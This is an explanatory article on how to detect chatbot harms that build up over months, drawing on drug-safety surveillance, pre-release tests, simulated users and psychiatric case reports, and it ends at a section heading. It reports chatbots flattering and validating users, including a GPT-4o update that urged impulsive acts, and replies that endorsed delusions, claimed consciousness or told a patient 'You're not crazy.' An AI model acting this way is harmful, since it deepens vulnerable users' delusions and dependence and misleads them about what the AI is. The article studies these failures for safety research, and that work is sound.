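# Detecting harms from AI assistants that emerge only over months of use

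## Slow harms and how drug safety looks for them

Some harms from using chatbots may develop so gradually that no single conversation looks wrong. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases. One user mentions low mood ten times in a single conversation, and another mentions it once a week for ten weeks. Both produce about the same amount of text, but the first may only be curious about the subject, while the second may have a lasting problem. A reviewer who reads the weekly conversations one at a time finds a mild remark in each and no reason to act.

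*Slow harm* is harm to a user that builds up over many conversations and may not be visible in any one of them. Similarly, a drug can do well in its trials and still injure people who take it for years, so regulators keep looking for injuries after it goes on sale. This work, called pharmacovigilance, has its own reporting systems, statistics and study designs, which several research groups want to apply to chatbots.

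### What might build up

In *emotional dependence*, a user relies on a chatbot for emotional needs to a degree that causes distress or displaces other relationships. *Belief drift* is a gradual change in what a user believes or values through repeated conversations with a chatbot. Months of agreeable replies may strengthen a delusion. "AI psychosis" is an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen alongside chatbot use. A less obvious possible harm is loss of skill, since people who hand a mental task to a machine may get worse at doing it themselves. Mitchell and colleagues point to earlier research on satellite navigation and people's ability to find their own way.

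Williams, Zannone and Mateen (2026), in *Alignment Plausibility*, say these patterns develop over weeks and months. They argue that current safeguards would flag none of them, because providers designed those safeguards to catch acute danger, especially talk of suicide and self-harm.

Several features of current products could make small effects add up. When a chatbot has memory across conversations, details from one session shape its replies in the next, and a mistaken assumption about the user can persist as easily as a useful preference. Personalisation fits the tone and content of replies to the individual. Chatbots also tend towards *sycophancy*, agreeing with users whether or not they are right. Mitchell and colleagues add human-likeness, since people may become attached to a program that seems to them like a person. Williams and colleagues see a commercial pressure behind all this,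 because providers earn more from users who keep talking, while good psychological support often involves some friction.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, sketch how such features might combine. In their illustration, a user repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, the replies settle on the explanations that this user accepts, and the alternatives become harder to consider. The paper hypothesizes that the feedback between user and product may be tighter with a chatbot than with a social media feed, because a chatbot can compose a new answer to the user's latest objection, while a feed mostly selects and orders existing posts.

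### Why regulators keep looking after approval

Before a company can sell a new drug, it runs clinical trials large enough to show that the drug works, which usually takes far fewer people than finding the rarer harms would. European and American regulators use *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline from the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), for drugs that people will take for more than six months against conditions that do not threaten life. The guideline puts the usual total at about 1,500 people, with 300 to 600 on the drug for six months and 100 for a year. ICH does not expect a programme of this size to characterise events that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

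Practice is close to the guideline. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) examined 161 standard medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. The median number of people who had taken a medicine before its approval was 1,708. Of the 84 medicines meant for chronic use, 49 had been taken for a year by fewer than 1,000 people.

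ICH asks for only small numbers of people to be followed long term because, in past experience, most drug side effects first appear within a few months. It calls for more people, longer follow-up or both when there is reason to suspect effects that appear late or worsen over time. If the same standard applied to chatbots, a suspicion of slow harm would be grounds for larger or longer studies.

A drug may cause a harm that never appears in its trial, but a short calculation bounds how common that harm could be. Suppose *n* people take a drug and none has a particular event, such as liver failure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound on the rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, this bound is approximately 3/*n* when *p* is small, a result known as the *rule of three*.

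Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that studies before approval generally have fewer than 3,000 participants. If none of 3,000 participants has the event, the upper bound on its rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A trial of that size could therefore miss a harm that would affect a million people if a chatbot had a billion users. For ICH's 100 patients over a year, the bound is 3%. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, but the bound is higher because they have fewer participants. If 150 of the 3,000 participants were teenagers and none of them had the event, the rate among teenagers could still be as high as 2%.

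The rule can bound the rate of a slow harm only under two conditions. First, *n* has to count people whom investigators have followed for long enough, so three thousand single conversations set no bound on what happens in the sixth month. Second, the count of events has to be zero, and it never is for troubles that are common anyway, such as loneliness or low mood. For those, investigators have to detect an excess over the usual rate, which takes far more people.

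Duijnhoven and colleagues give the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. In a 2007 pooled analysis of trials, about 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had a heart attack, and the odds were 1.43 times as high for patients on the drug, or about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients. A single trial would need about 30,000 people on the drug and 30,000 off it to reliably detect a difference that small.

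### Thalidomide

The modern system of monitoring drugs after they go on sale grew out of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was a sedative and morning sickness remedy that doctors in more than 50 countries adopted as a safer choice than barbiturates. It caused severe malformations in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* puts the number of affected infants at about 12,000, of whom 40% died. The United States avoided the disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, withheld approval for lack of safety data.

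The warning about thalidomide came from doctors who noticed harm in their own patients. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations, normally present in about 1.5% of births, had occurred in as many as 20% of births to women who had taken the drug. Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) describes how governments then set up routine systems for collecting such reports. Britain introduced the Yellow Card, a standard form for reporting a suspected drug reaction, in 1964, and ten countries joined an international monitoring programme under the World Health Organization in 1968.

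Thalidomide's harm was in some ways easy to detect. The injury was rare, severe and plain to see at birth, and an obstetrician could compare mothers who had taken the drug with mothers who had not. Slow harm from a chatbot would usually lack these advantages. Duijnhoven and colleagues point out that voluntary reports can reveal a drug's rare effects, because somebody notices them, but fail for common illnesses that take a long time to develop. Loneliness that grows over a year is much closer to that kind of illness, and neither the user nor a doctor has an obvious reason to suspect the chatbot.

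### From signal to action

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) defines the terms used in drug safety. An *adverse event* is something bad that happens to a person during or after use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A *spontaneous report* is an account of such an event that someone chooses to send in, rather than one that investigators find by systematic follow-up. The sender can be a doctor, patient, relative, friend or lawyer. The agency lists the development of dependency among its examples of events that may count as serious even when they put nobody in hospital, so drug regulators already recognise that a product can harm people by making them depend on it.

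A *signal* is information that suggests a possible new link between a product and an adverse event, strong enough to investigate but not proof. In the European Union, signals are handled in a fixed order. The European Medicines Agency, national regulators and drug companies all search for them, mostly in databases of reports. They then validate each candidate by checking whether the documents behind it contain enough evidence to justify more work. A regulator confirms that the signal deserves the attention of the agency's expert committee, which decides how urgent it is. The committee then makes a full assessment using whatever evidence exists, including studies stronger than the original reports. It may recommend a new warning on the label, a restriction on who may take the drug, withdrawal from the market or no action. A confirmed signal does not establish that the drug caused the adverse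 event, and assessment refutes some signals.

After the pooled analysis of rosiglitazone, American regulators changed the drug's label and restricted prescriptions, and the European agency suspended its authorisation.

Research on chatbots and delusions is near the beginning of such a chain. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) examines 185 accounts from people who came forward with mental health harms they believed a chatbot had contributed to. Its stated aim was to characterise preliminary safety signals, because no surveillance data existed. It does not estimate how common the harms are or determine whether the chatbots caused them.

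Judging whether a product caused the harm behind a signal also requires knowing the exposure and the denominator. *Exposure* is which version of the chatbot a person used, with which features, how much and for how long. The *denominator* is the number of people with that exposure, or the total time they spent with it. Reports provide only the numerator, the number of reported cases. A hundred reports of psychosis would be alarming for a product with a thousand users, but for one with a billion users they might be fewer than coincidence alone would produce, since some people develop psychosis in any given month whatever software they use. McBride's observation was persuasive because it compared two rates, 20% and 1.5%, which can't be calculated without a denominator.

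*Confounding* is a misleading association that arises because the groups being compared already differed. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 heavy users of a chatbot were lonely to begin with, compared with 200 of 1,000 light users. Over the next year, 20% of the lonely people and 5% of everyone else become depressed, regardless of how much they use the chatbot. Among the heavy users, 120 lonely people and 20 others become depressed, for a total of 140. Among the light users, 40 lonely people and 40 others do, for a total of 80. Heavy users therefore have 1.75 times the rate of depression, even though the chatbot caused none of it. Li and colleagues describe the same problem. If a user grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it because of the isolation, or both. Distinguishing these possibilities requires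 comparison groups and repeated measurements, which cohort studies and randomised trials can provide.

### Carrying the method over to AI

The proposal to treat software this way is called *algorithmovigilance*. Peter Embí, a medical informatics researcher, coined the term in 2021 for the evaluation, monitoring, understanding and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care. In Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí argues that nobody would give patients a new drug without first showing that it is safe and effective. He adds that algorithms vary even more than drugs do, because their effects depend on who uses them and how they fit into a clinic's work.

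Balendran and colleagues made the proposal more specific with five practices from drug safety. Hospitals and developers would keep evaluating a system after approval, at new sites and on later data. Anyone in contact with the system, including patients, could file a case report. The reports would use a shared vocabulary, as drug reports do, so that analysts could pool them. Investigators would ask whether the system caused the reported event. Known adverse events would appear in documents that doctors and patients can read.

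Methods for finding the cause of a harm carry over only partly from drugs to AI. With a drug, a doctor can stop the treatment to see whether the symptom goes away, then sometimes restart it to see whether the symptom returns. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest reproducing the error and removing components of the system until the faulty one is found. That suits a program that misreads a scan, but a slow harm may involve no error to reproduce, only a long run of individually acceptable replies. Rerunning the conversation also does not recreate its effect on the person. Stopping and restarting use, as with a drug, may be a better test for chatbot users, at least if the effect can fade.

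Other researchers have since extended the idea from clinical software to general chatbots. Williams and colleagues want providers to track how a user's conversations develop across sessions and to set up adverse event reporting. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), which considers whether AI psychosis should be a separate diagnosis, suggests adapting the Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI and having regulators make surveillance compulsory.

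The analogy with drugs is imperfect because a tablet's contents stay the same from month to month, while a provider can alter a chatbot overnight without telling anyone. A year of use may therefore cover several different products, and a report that omits the model version is much less useful. Memory and personalisation add to the problem, because two people using the same version on the same day may get quite different responses.

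A doctor decides how much of a drug a patient takes, usually for reasons noted in the patient's record, but chatbot users decide for themselves from hour to hour, and their mood may affect the decision. In drug research, a finding that harm rises with use is often good evidence of causation. It is weaker evidence for chatbots, because heavy use can be a result of the harm as well as a cause. Most users also have no prescriber, so nobody records when they started, sees them again after three months, or asks about side effects.

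The hardest difference to deal with is that harm from an AI assistant is less clearly defined than harm from a drug. The European definition of an adverse event requires a medical occurrence, and liver failure clearly qualifies. A new conviction about one's family, or a slow change of political opinion, may not, and the person who holds it may be glad of it. Li and colleagues insist that change is not harmful in itself, since people ask for advice partly to change their minds, and some studies of companion chatbots have found that users feel less lonely for a while after a conversation. Before investigators can count cases of belief drift, they have to say which changes are harmful and defend the choice. In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, a paper from Microsoft, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) conclude that nobody can monitor psychological harm directly, because it depends so much on the individual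 user and may emerge only over repeated conversations. They propose counting risky behaviours in the chatbot's replies instead. Providers can do that at scale, but the count covers only the chatbot's side of the conversation, so evidence about the user has to come from elsewhere.

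## Tests before release and simulated users

Before releasing a model, AI companies mostly test it on one conversation at a time. A *per-conversation test* scores each conversation without using the user's earlier ones. Testers collect a set of prompts or partial conversations, have the new model reply to each, and grade the replies against a written policy. The grader is usually a *classifier*, a program that labels text for particular features and is often a language model itself. The new model's score is the share of its replies that comply with the policy.

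OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card, a public document on the model's safety testing, describes a fairly realistic pre-release test. OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last reply in each. A program then labelled the new replies, which gave an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would break the rules in ordinary use.

A model can get a perfect score on a test like this and still cause harm that builds up over months, because the test catches only replies that are bad enough to fail when judged individually.

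### The arithmetic of small shifts

Suppose, as an invented example, that each conversation with a chatbot strengthens a user's belief that a sibling can't be trusted by an average of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers ask people to rate the belief before and after one conversation. People rarely answer the same question identically twice, so the measured changes have a standard deviation of 5 points, nearly all of it noise. To have an 80% chance of detecting the average shift at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need

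*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 5 / 0.2)² = 70² = 4,900 conversations.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the study's power. A study of 500 conversations would have about a one-in-seven chance of detecting the shift.

A user who talks to the chatbot three times a week has about 150 conversations in a year. If every 0.2-point shift persists, the shifts add up to about 30 points, enough to move someone from doubting a claim to firmly believing it.

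Beliefs may also drift back. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between conversations, the total after *n* conversations is 2 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) points. It levels off near 2 points, where each conversation adds 0.2 and the gap before the next one removes 0.2. In general, the limit is the shift per conversation divided by the fraction that fades. If only 1% fades, the limit is 20 points, and the user has moved about 16 points by the end of the year.

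The same result from a single conversation is therefore compatible with a change of 2, 16 or 30 points after a year. Testing more single conversations would measure the 0.2-point shift more precisely but would not show whether it fades. Finding that out requires measuring the same people repeatedly, as randomised trials of repeated use can do. Such a study might not need many people. With the same noise, 49 participants would be enough to detect an accumulated shift of 2 points if nothing else changed their beliefs in the meantime. Over months something else usually does, so the study also needs a comparison group.

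### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing.

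The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update combined a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

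Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of tasks without any users. The tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it.

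Some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before launch reported that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their main concern was its tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy either. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI researchers were working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

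OpenAI therefore had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against the impressions of a few testers, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. After watching early use and feedback for two days, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

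The A/B test failed because it measured approval, and sycophantic replies are pleasant to receive. Analyses of conversation logs have similarly found that users rate disempowering conversations favourably. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A longer trial would have helped only if it had measured something besides user approval.

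OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, reliability or deception, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

OpenAI's account includes no follow-up of the people who used the model, so the episode does not demonstrate gradual harm. The sycophancy was obvious to users within single conversations, which is why the update lasted only a few days. A milder version might have stayed in place for months.

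OpenAI's later tests come closer to the problem. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, introduced tests for emotional reliance and for replies to users with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. According to the *GPT-5.1 System Card*, published the next month, the offline tests typically use very long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card shows that by May 2026 OpenAI was also testing models in extended conversations with simulated users, and *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists the same kind of test.

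### Replaying long conversations

A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so testers can insert a long history before a test message and see whether it changes the reply. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, did this with five models, using a conversation in which a user gradually becomes delusional.

A researcher produced the history by playing "Lee", a fictional user with depression, dissociation and social withdrawal, in a real ChatGPT conversation with GPT-5.0 Instant. Over 116 turns, or roughly 22,000 words, Lee went from speculating about philosophy to being convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima, had claimed to be conscious and was helping Lee log evidence.

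The researchers then sent each model messages in Lee's voice, such as one proposing to stop his psychiatric medication and another proposing to cut off his family. They sent twelve of the messages three times each: with no conversation history, with the first 50 turns, and with all 116. They sent four more only with the full history. The models gave 200 replies, and human raters scored 195 of them without knowing which model had written each one. The risk score, from 0 to 3, averages four behaviours: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising the user to act on it, and making misleading claims about AI. The safety score averages four others: challenging the delusion, showing concern, suggesting outside help, and calming the user down.

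| Model | Mean risk | Mean safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No significant change; risk was already 1.65 with no history |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 at 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 at 50 turns |

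Tests without conversation history would have made GPT-4o and Gemini look much safer than they were by turn 116. They would also have understated the safety of Claude and GPT-5.2. Given Lee's statements in isolation, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated them as metaphor or philosophy. With 50 turns of history, it treated them as signs of illness, and in some replies it apologised for its earlier part in the conversation.

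Some of the bad replies would have been hard to catch with a simple checklist. After 50 turns, Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilisers, but the reason it gave was that they protected his ability to catalogue glitches in the simulation. A grader that checked only for sound advice about medication would have passed this reply.

The study used one invented history that grew more extreme as it grew longer, so it can't separate the effect of length from the effect of content. It collected only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history, although two combinations repeated five times gave largely consistent results. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the small number of models and the use of an adaptive script. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are no guide to the products people use now. For the design of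 tests, the finding that history can reverse a verdict matters more than the scores.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real chat histories instead. The researchers selected 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusions or other psychological harm linked to chatbots. The model under test wrote its own reply to each of the user's messages, and a language model graded the replies. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's delusion, in 15.6% of its graded replies, compared with 86.2% for the original chatbots. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because the researchers had picked stretches where the original replies were bad. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of those original replies, it showed delusional behaviours in only 50.3% of its new ones.

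Moore and colleagues also added earlier messages from the same conversations. With 350 more messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional behaviour by GPT-5.4 became more common with longer histories, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer in the Nicholls experiment. The two studies used different models and measures, but the different kinds of history may also partly explain the results. Lee's decline is easy to follow, while a real user's messages may mix signs of crisis with hundreds of ordinary remarks.

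In a replay, the model under test continues a conversation that another model helped to create, and its own replies never affect what the user writes next. This limitation could matter a great deal, because *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), using a statistical model of conversations between people and chatbots, found that the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages was the strongest influence sustaining delusional content. A replay can show how a model handles a conversation that is already delusional, but not whether that model would have let it become delusional.

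### Simulating the user

For the conversation to develop freely, something has to generate the user's side as well. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, did this with probability theory alone. Their simulated user is unsure about some fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

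1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to the user's current belief.
2. The bot receives two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The bot reports one piece. With probability *π* it is sycophantic and reports whatever best supports the opinion just stated, even if that means making something up. Otherwise it picks a piece at random and reports it accurately.
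4. The user revises the belief by Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update on evidence, while assuming that the bot is impartial.

Each report shifts the user's odds by a factor of (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5 towards the claim it supports. A single misleading report raises belief in the falsehood from 50% to 60%, and 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones raise it past 99%. The process reinforces itself because a user who leans towards the falsehood is more likely to state it, and a sycophantic bot then supplies more support for it.

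The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial bot. It happened in half the conversations when every reply was sycophantic, and even at *π* = 0.1 it happened significantly more often than with the impartial bot.

Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. Restricting the bot to true statements lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, because the bot could still choose which truths to mention. Users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic also did better, but they were still at increased risk when *π* was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above that range, they quickly detected the sycophancy and discounted what the bot reported. Moderate sycophancy may therefore be harder to guard against than the blatant kind in the April 2025 update.

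The simulation shows that a harmful spiral can happen even when the user isn't gullible and the chatbot doesn't lie, but it cannot measure how often spirals happen. It also assumes that the user never forgets, so every shift in belief persists. If the belief drifted back towards 50% between rounds, it would be harder for the same bot to push the user past 99%.

Other researchers use a language model to write the user's messages. They give it a personality, a problem and a goal, and have it talk to the chatbot under test. Another model grades the conversation. An early example was Spiral-Bench, which the AI researcher Sam Paech published in 2025. According to The Decoder, it ran 30 conversations of 20 turns each, with Kimi-K2 playing a trusting and easily influenced "seeker". GPT-5 and o3 scored over 86 points for safety, and DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4.

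Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, built their simulated users more systematically. They paired each of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression, mania and insecure attachment, with each of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each of the 30 users had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. Concerning behaviour became more common as conversations went on, and the increase was steepest for users with mania or psychosis. Chatbots showed less of this behaviour with simulated users who had no vulnerability.

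The increase over time partly reflects the test's design, because the simulated user was instructed to look for a safety failure and the conversation ended once it had produced one. Even so, the results show that support that would be harmless for most people can reinforce a particular person's problem, a pattern that a test of single replies would miss.

Ten or twenty turns can fit into one evening, so to simulate months of use, designers have to give the simulated user a memory and circumstances that change between conversations. In *Momento* (2026), the simulated user has a profile, goals and hidden states that change from session to session, and each message takes earlier sessions into account. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) generates sessions spanning weeks to months, during which a user may gradually lose interest in a favourite film director. Both projects test how well assistants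 remember and use information, but the same methods could be used to test for harms that develop slowly.

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) comes closer to that. It simulates classrooms of students who sometimes consult a chatbot, over 15 days in one experiment and 50 in another. The researchers compared six sets of chatbot instructions with a condition that had no chatbot, and tracked each student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, dependence on AI and school attendance. These outcomes differed with the instructions. But "dependence" here is a number in a program, and the chatbot's effect on it depends on how the researchers designed the simulated students.

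### How far to trust a simulated user

Language models are not very good at imitating ordinary users. In a search task, *AutoSim* (2026) found that simulated users wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8. Telling the models to be terse and giving them examples of real messages changed the averages, but a classifier could still tell simulated sessions from real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and also found a large gap.

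Differences between simulated and real users can change a test's result. In customer service tasks, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found simulated customers too polite, too cooperative and too ready to volunteer information. AI agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people, but up to 77.8% of the time with some simulated customers.

Weilnhammer and colleagues, by contrast, have evidence that simulated exchanges can be realistic. Clinicians rated theirs 4.15 out of 5 for realism on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. But a plausible exchange may not be typical, and a series of plausible exchanges may not resemble a year of any real person's conversations. Small errors also accumulate. In the invented example above, a simulator that overstated the shift per conversation by 0.1 points would overstate the total shift by 15 points after 150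 conversations, assuming none of it faded.

Test results also depend on which users are simulated. In the Weilnhammer study, the chatbots' scores varied widely with the user's vulnerability, so a different mix of users would have changed the overall result. Designers usually base personas on recognised disorders or published cases, which leaves out people whose problems fit neither. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) try to make simulated users less stereotyped by training them on relationships between psychological factors drawn from 516 psychotherapy cases. These users behaved more diversely than those of earlier patient simulators and exposed safety failures in prolonged conversations. But someone slowly growing dependent on a chatbot may never have seen a therapist, so psychotherapy cases may not represent them.

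Researchers also often test a model through its programming interface, without the instructions, memory and safeguards that the provider adds to the app people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared ChatGPT's app with its programming interface, using the same kind of simulated user, and found large differences in behaviour. Results from the same model also changed when the researchers repeated the test two months later.

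Better simulators could reduce all of these problems, but no simulator can show that a real person changes. In their paper on the lessons of social media, Li and colleagues distinguish a chatbot's behaviour, such as repeated endorsement, from a change in how someone uses it and from an outcome such as less satisfaction with human relationships. Simulated-user tests measure the chatbot's behaviour. They can also generate numbers for changes in use and for outcomes, but those numbers come from the designers' assumptions or from a language model's predictions of how people react.

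Defenders of these tests can reply that developers control how a chatbot behaves. If it reliably endorses delusions or encourages users to rely on it alone, a developer has good reason to fix it before anyone proves that it harms people over a year. Waiting for that proof would leave users exposed, and Nicholls and colleagues note that deliberately exposing vulnerable people to such replies would be ethically fraught. A simulation puts nobody at risk, can run on every new version and lets developers compare remedies. Weilnhammer and colleagues, for example, found that intervening early in an escalation reduced concerning behaviour later in the conversation.

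This is a good argument for running the tests, particularly for behaviours with an obvious route to harm. It is weaker for small, pleasant nudges, where the same behaviour could leave a user 2 points or 30 points from where they began. If a trial measured how much of a shift remains in real people after a week, designers could build that rate of fading into their simulated users and check whether the simulated changes match the changes in people the trial followed for longer.

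## Clinical cases and searches of health records

Clinicians sometimes see real people who changed while using a chatbot, which is evidence a simulation can't provide. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first such cases in the psychiatric literature, from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional with depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took an antidepressant and the stimulant methylphenidate, and had never had psychosis or mania. She had worked with language models, though never with chatbots, and understood the technology well.

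Ms. A started using GPT-4o after a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call. Besides everyday questions, she asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had made an AI copy of himself that she was meant to find. Over another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot more details about him and pressed it to "unlock" information.

The chat logs contain both warnings and encouragement. ChatGPT wrote that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. It also listed traces of him online and wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging that would let her build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

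Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could talk to her dead brother. Doctors stopped the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions resolved completely on the third, cariprazine, and she went home seven days later.

Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, which now ran on GPT-5. She named it Alfred and had long conversations with it about their relationship. She found the new model "much harder to manipulate". Three months later, after losing sleep during air travel, she again believed she was in contact with her brother, and she also believed ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital, restarted cariprazine and left after three days, with no persistent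 delusions.

### Judging the cause in one patient

Doctors face a similar problem when someone falls ill while taking a drug, because the drug may not be the cause. LiverTox, a reference work on liver injury from the US National Institutes of Health, describes the usual approach. Investigators first check whether the illness began after the patient started the drug. They then look at what happened when the patient stopped the drug (*dechallenge*) and when the patient restarted it (*rechallenge*). If the illness returns on rechallenge, the evidence that the drug caused it is much stronger. Investigators also have to rule out other causes.

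Ms. A's history appears to fit this pattern. She became psychotic soon after she began using a chatbot, recovered in hospital, and relapsed after she resumed. But several other things also changed at those times.

| | First episode | Recovery in hospital | Second episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Heavy use of GPT-4o | Apparently none | Heavy use of GPT-5 |
| Stimulant | Taking it | Stopped | Taking it again |
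| Antipsychotic | None | Taking one | Stopped |
| Sleep | Very little | Medication to help her sleep | Little, because of travel |

Any row of the table could account for the whole sequence, and so could several of them together.

The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto devised for all kinds of adverse drug reactions, turns such judgements into a score. It has ten questions, each worth between −1 and 2 points. A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". The LiverTox instructions give no point for a recovery that another treatment could explain, or for an ambiguous relapse. Ruling out other causes adds 2 points, while finding another possible cause subtracts 1.

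The scale wasn't designed for software, but it can be applied to Ms. A's first episode by treating ChatGPT as the suspected drug. ChatGPT gets 2 points because the psychosis followed the exposure and 1 because clinicians observed the psychosis directly. It loses 1 because other causes were possible. The total is 2, or "possible". A lenient scorer who also gave points for the recovery and the relapse would reach 5, or "probable". A sceptical scorer might object that Ms. A was already looking for an AI version of her brother when she first opened the chatbot, so the delusion may have come first. If the timing is unclear, the total falls to 0, or "doubtful".

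When a patient has taken several suspect drugs, the instructions require raters to score each one separately. Methylphenidate scores 3, one more than ChatGPT, because psychosis is already a recognised reaction to stimulants. A rater using the scale would therefore identify the stimulant as the cause, but the one-point difference mostly reflects how long doctors have known about each risk.

The scale also treats lost sleep as an alternative explanation, but the chatbot may have caused some of that sleep loss. Ms. A's first sleepless night was due to work, but she spent the second one talking to ChatGPT. In Harvard University's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous observes that people whose psychosis seems to have started with a chatbot have often stayed up all night with it and withdrawn from others. If a chatbot keeps someone awake and the lack of sleep brings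 on psychosis, the lost sleep is part of how the chatbot caused harm.

Pierre and colleagues are more confident that ChatGPT contributed to the first episode than to the second. The logs show the chatbot helping the first delusion to form, whereas the second episode arose largely without its encouragement, so the team thinks its part there may have been coincidental. Investigators of drug harms rarely have such a detailed record of an exposure, but the logs can't show whether the woman, who was sleepless, grieving and taking stimulants, would have become delusional without the chatbot.

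### Two British cases

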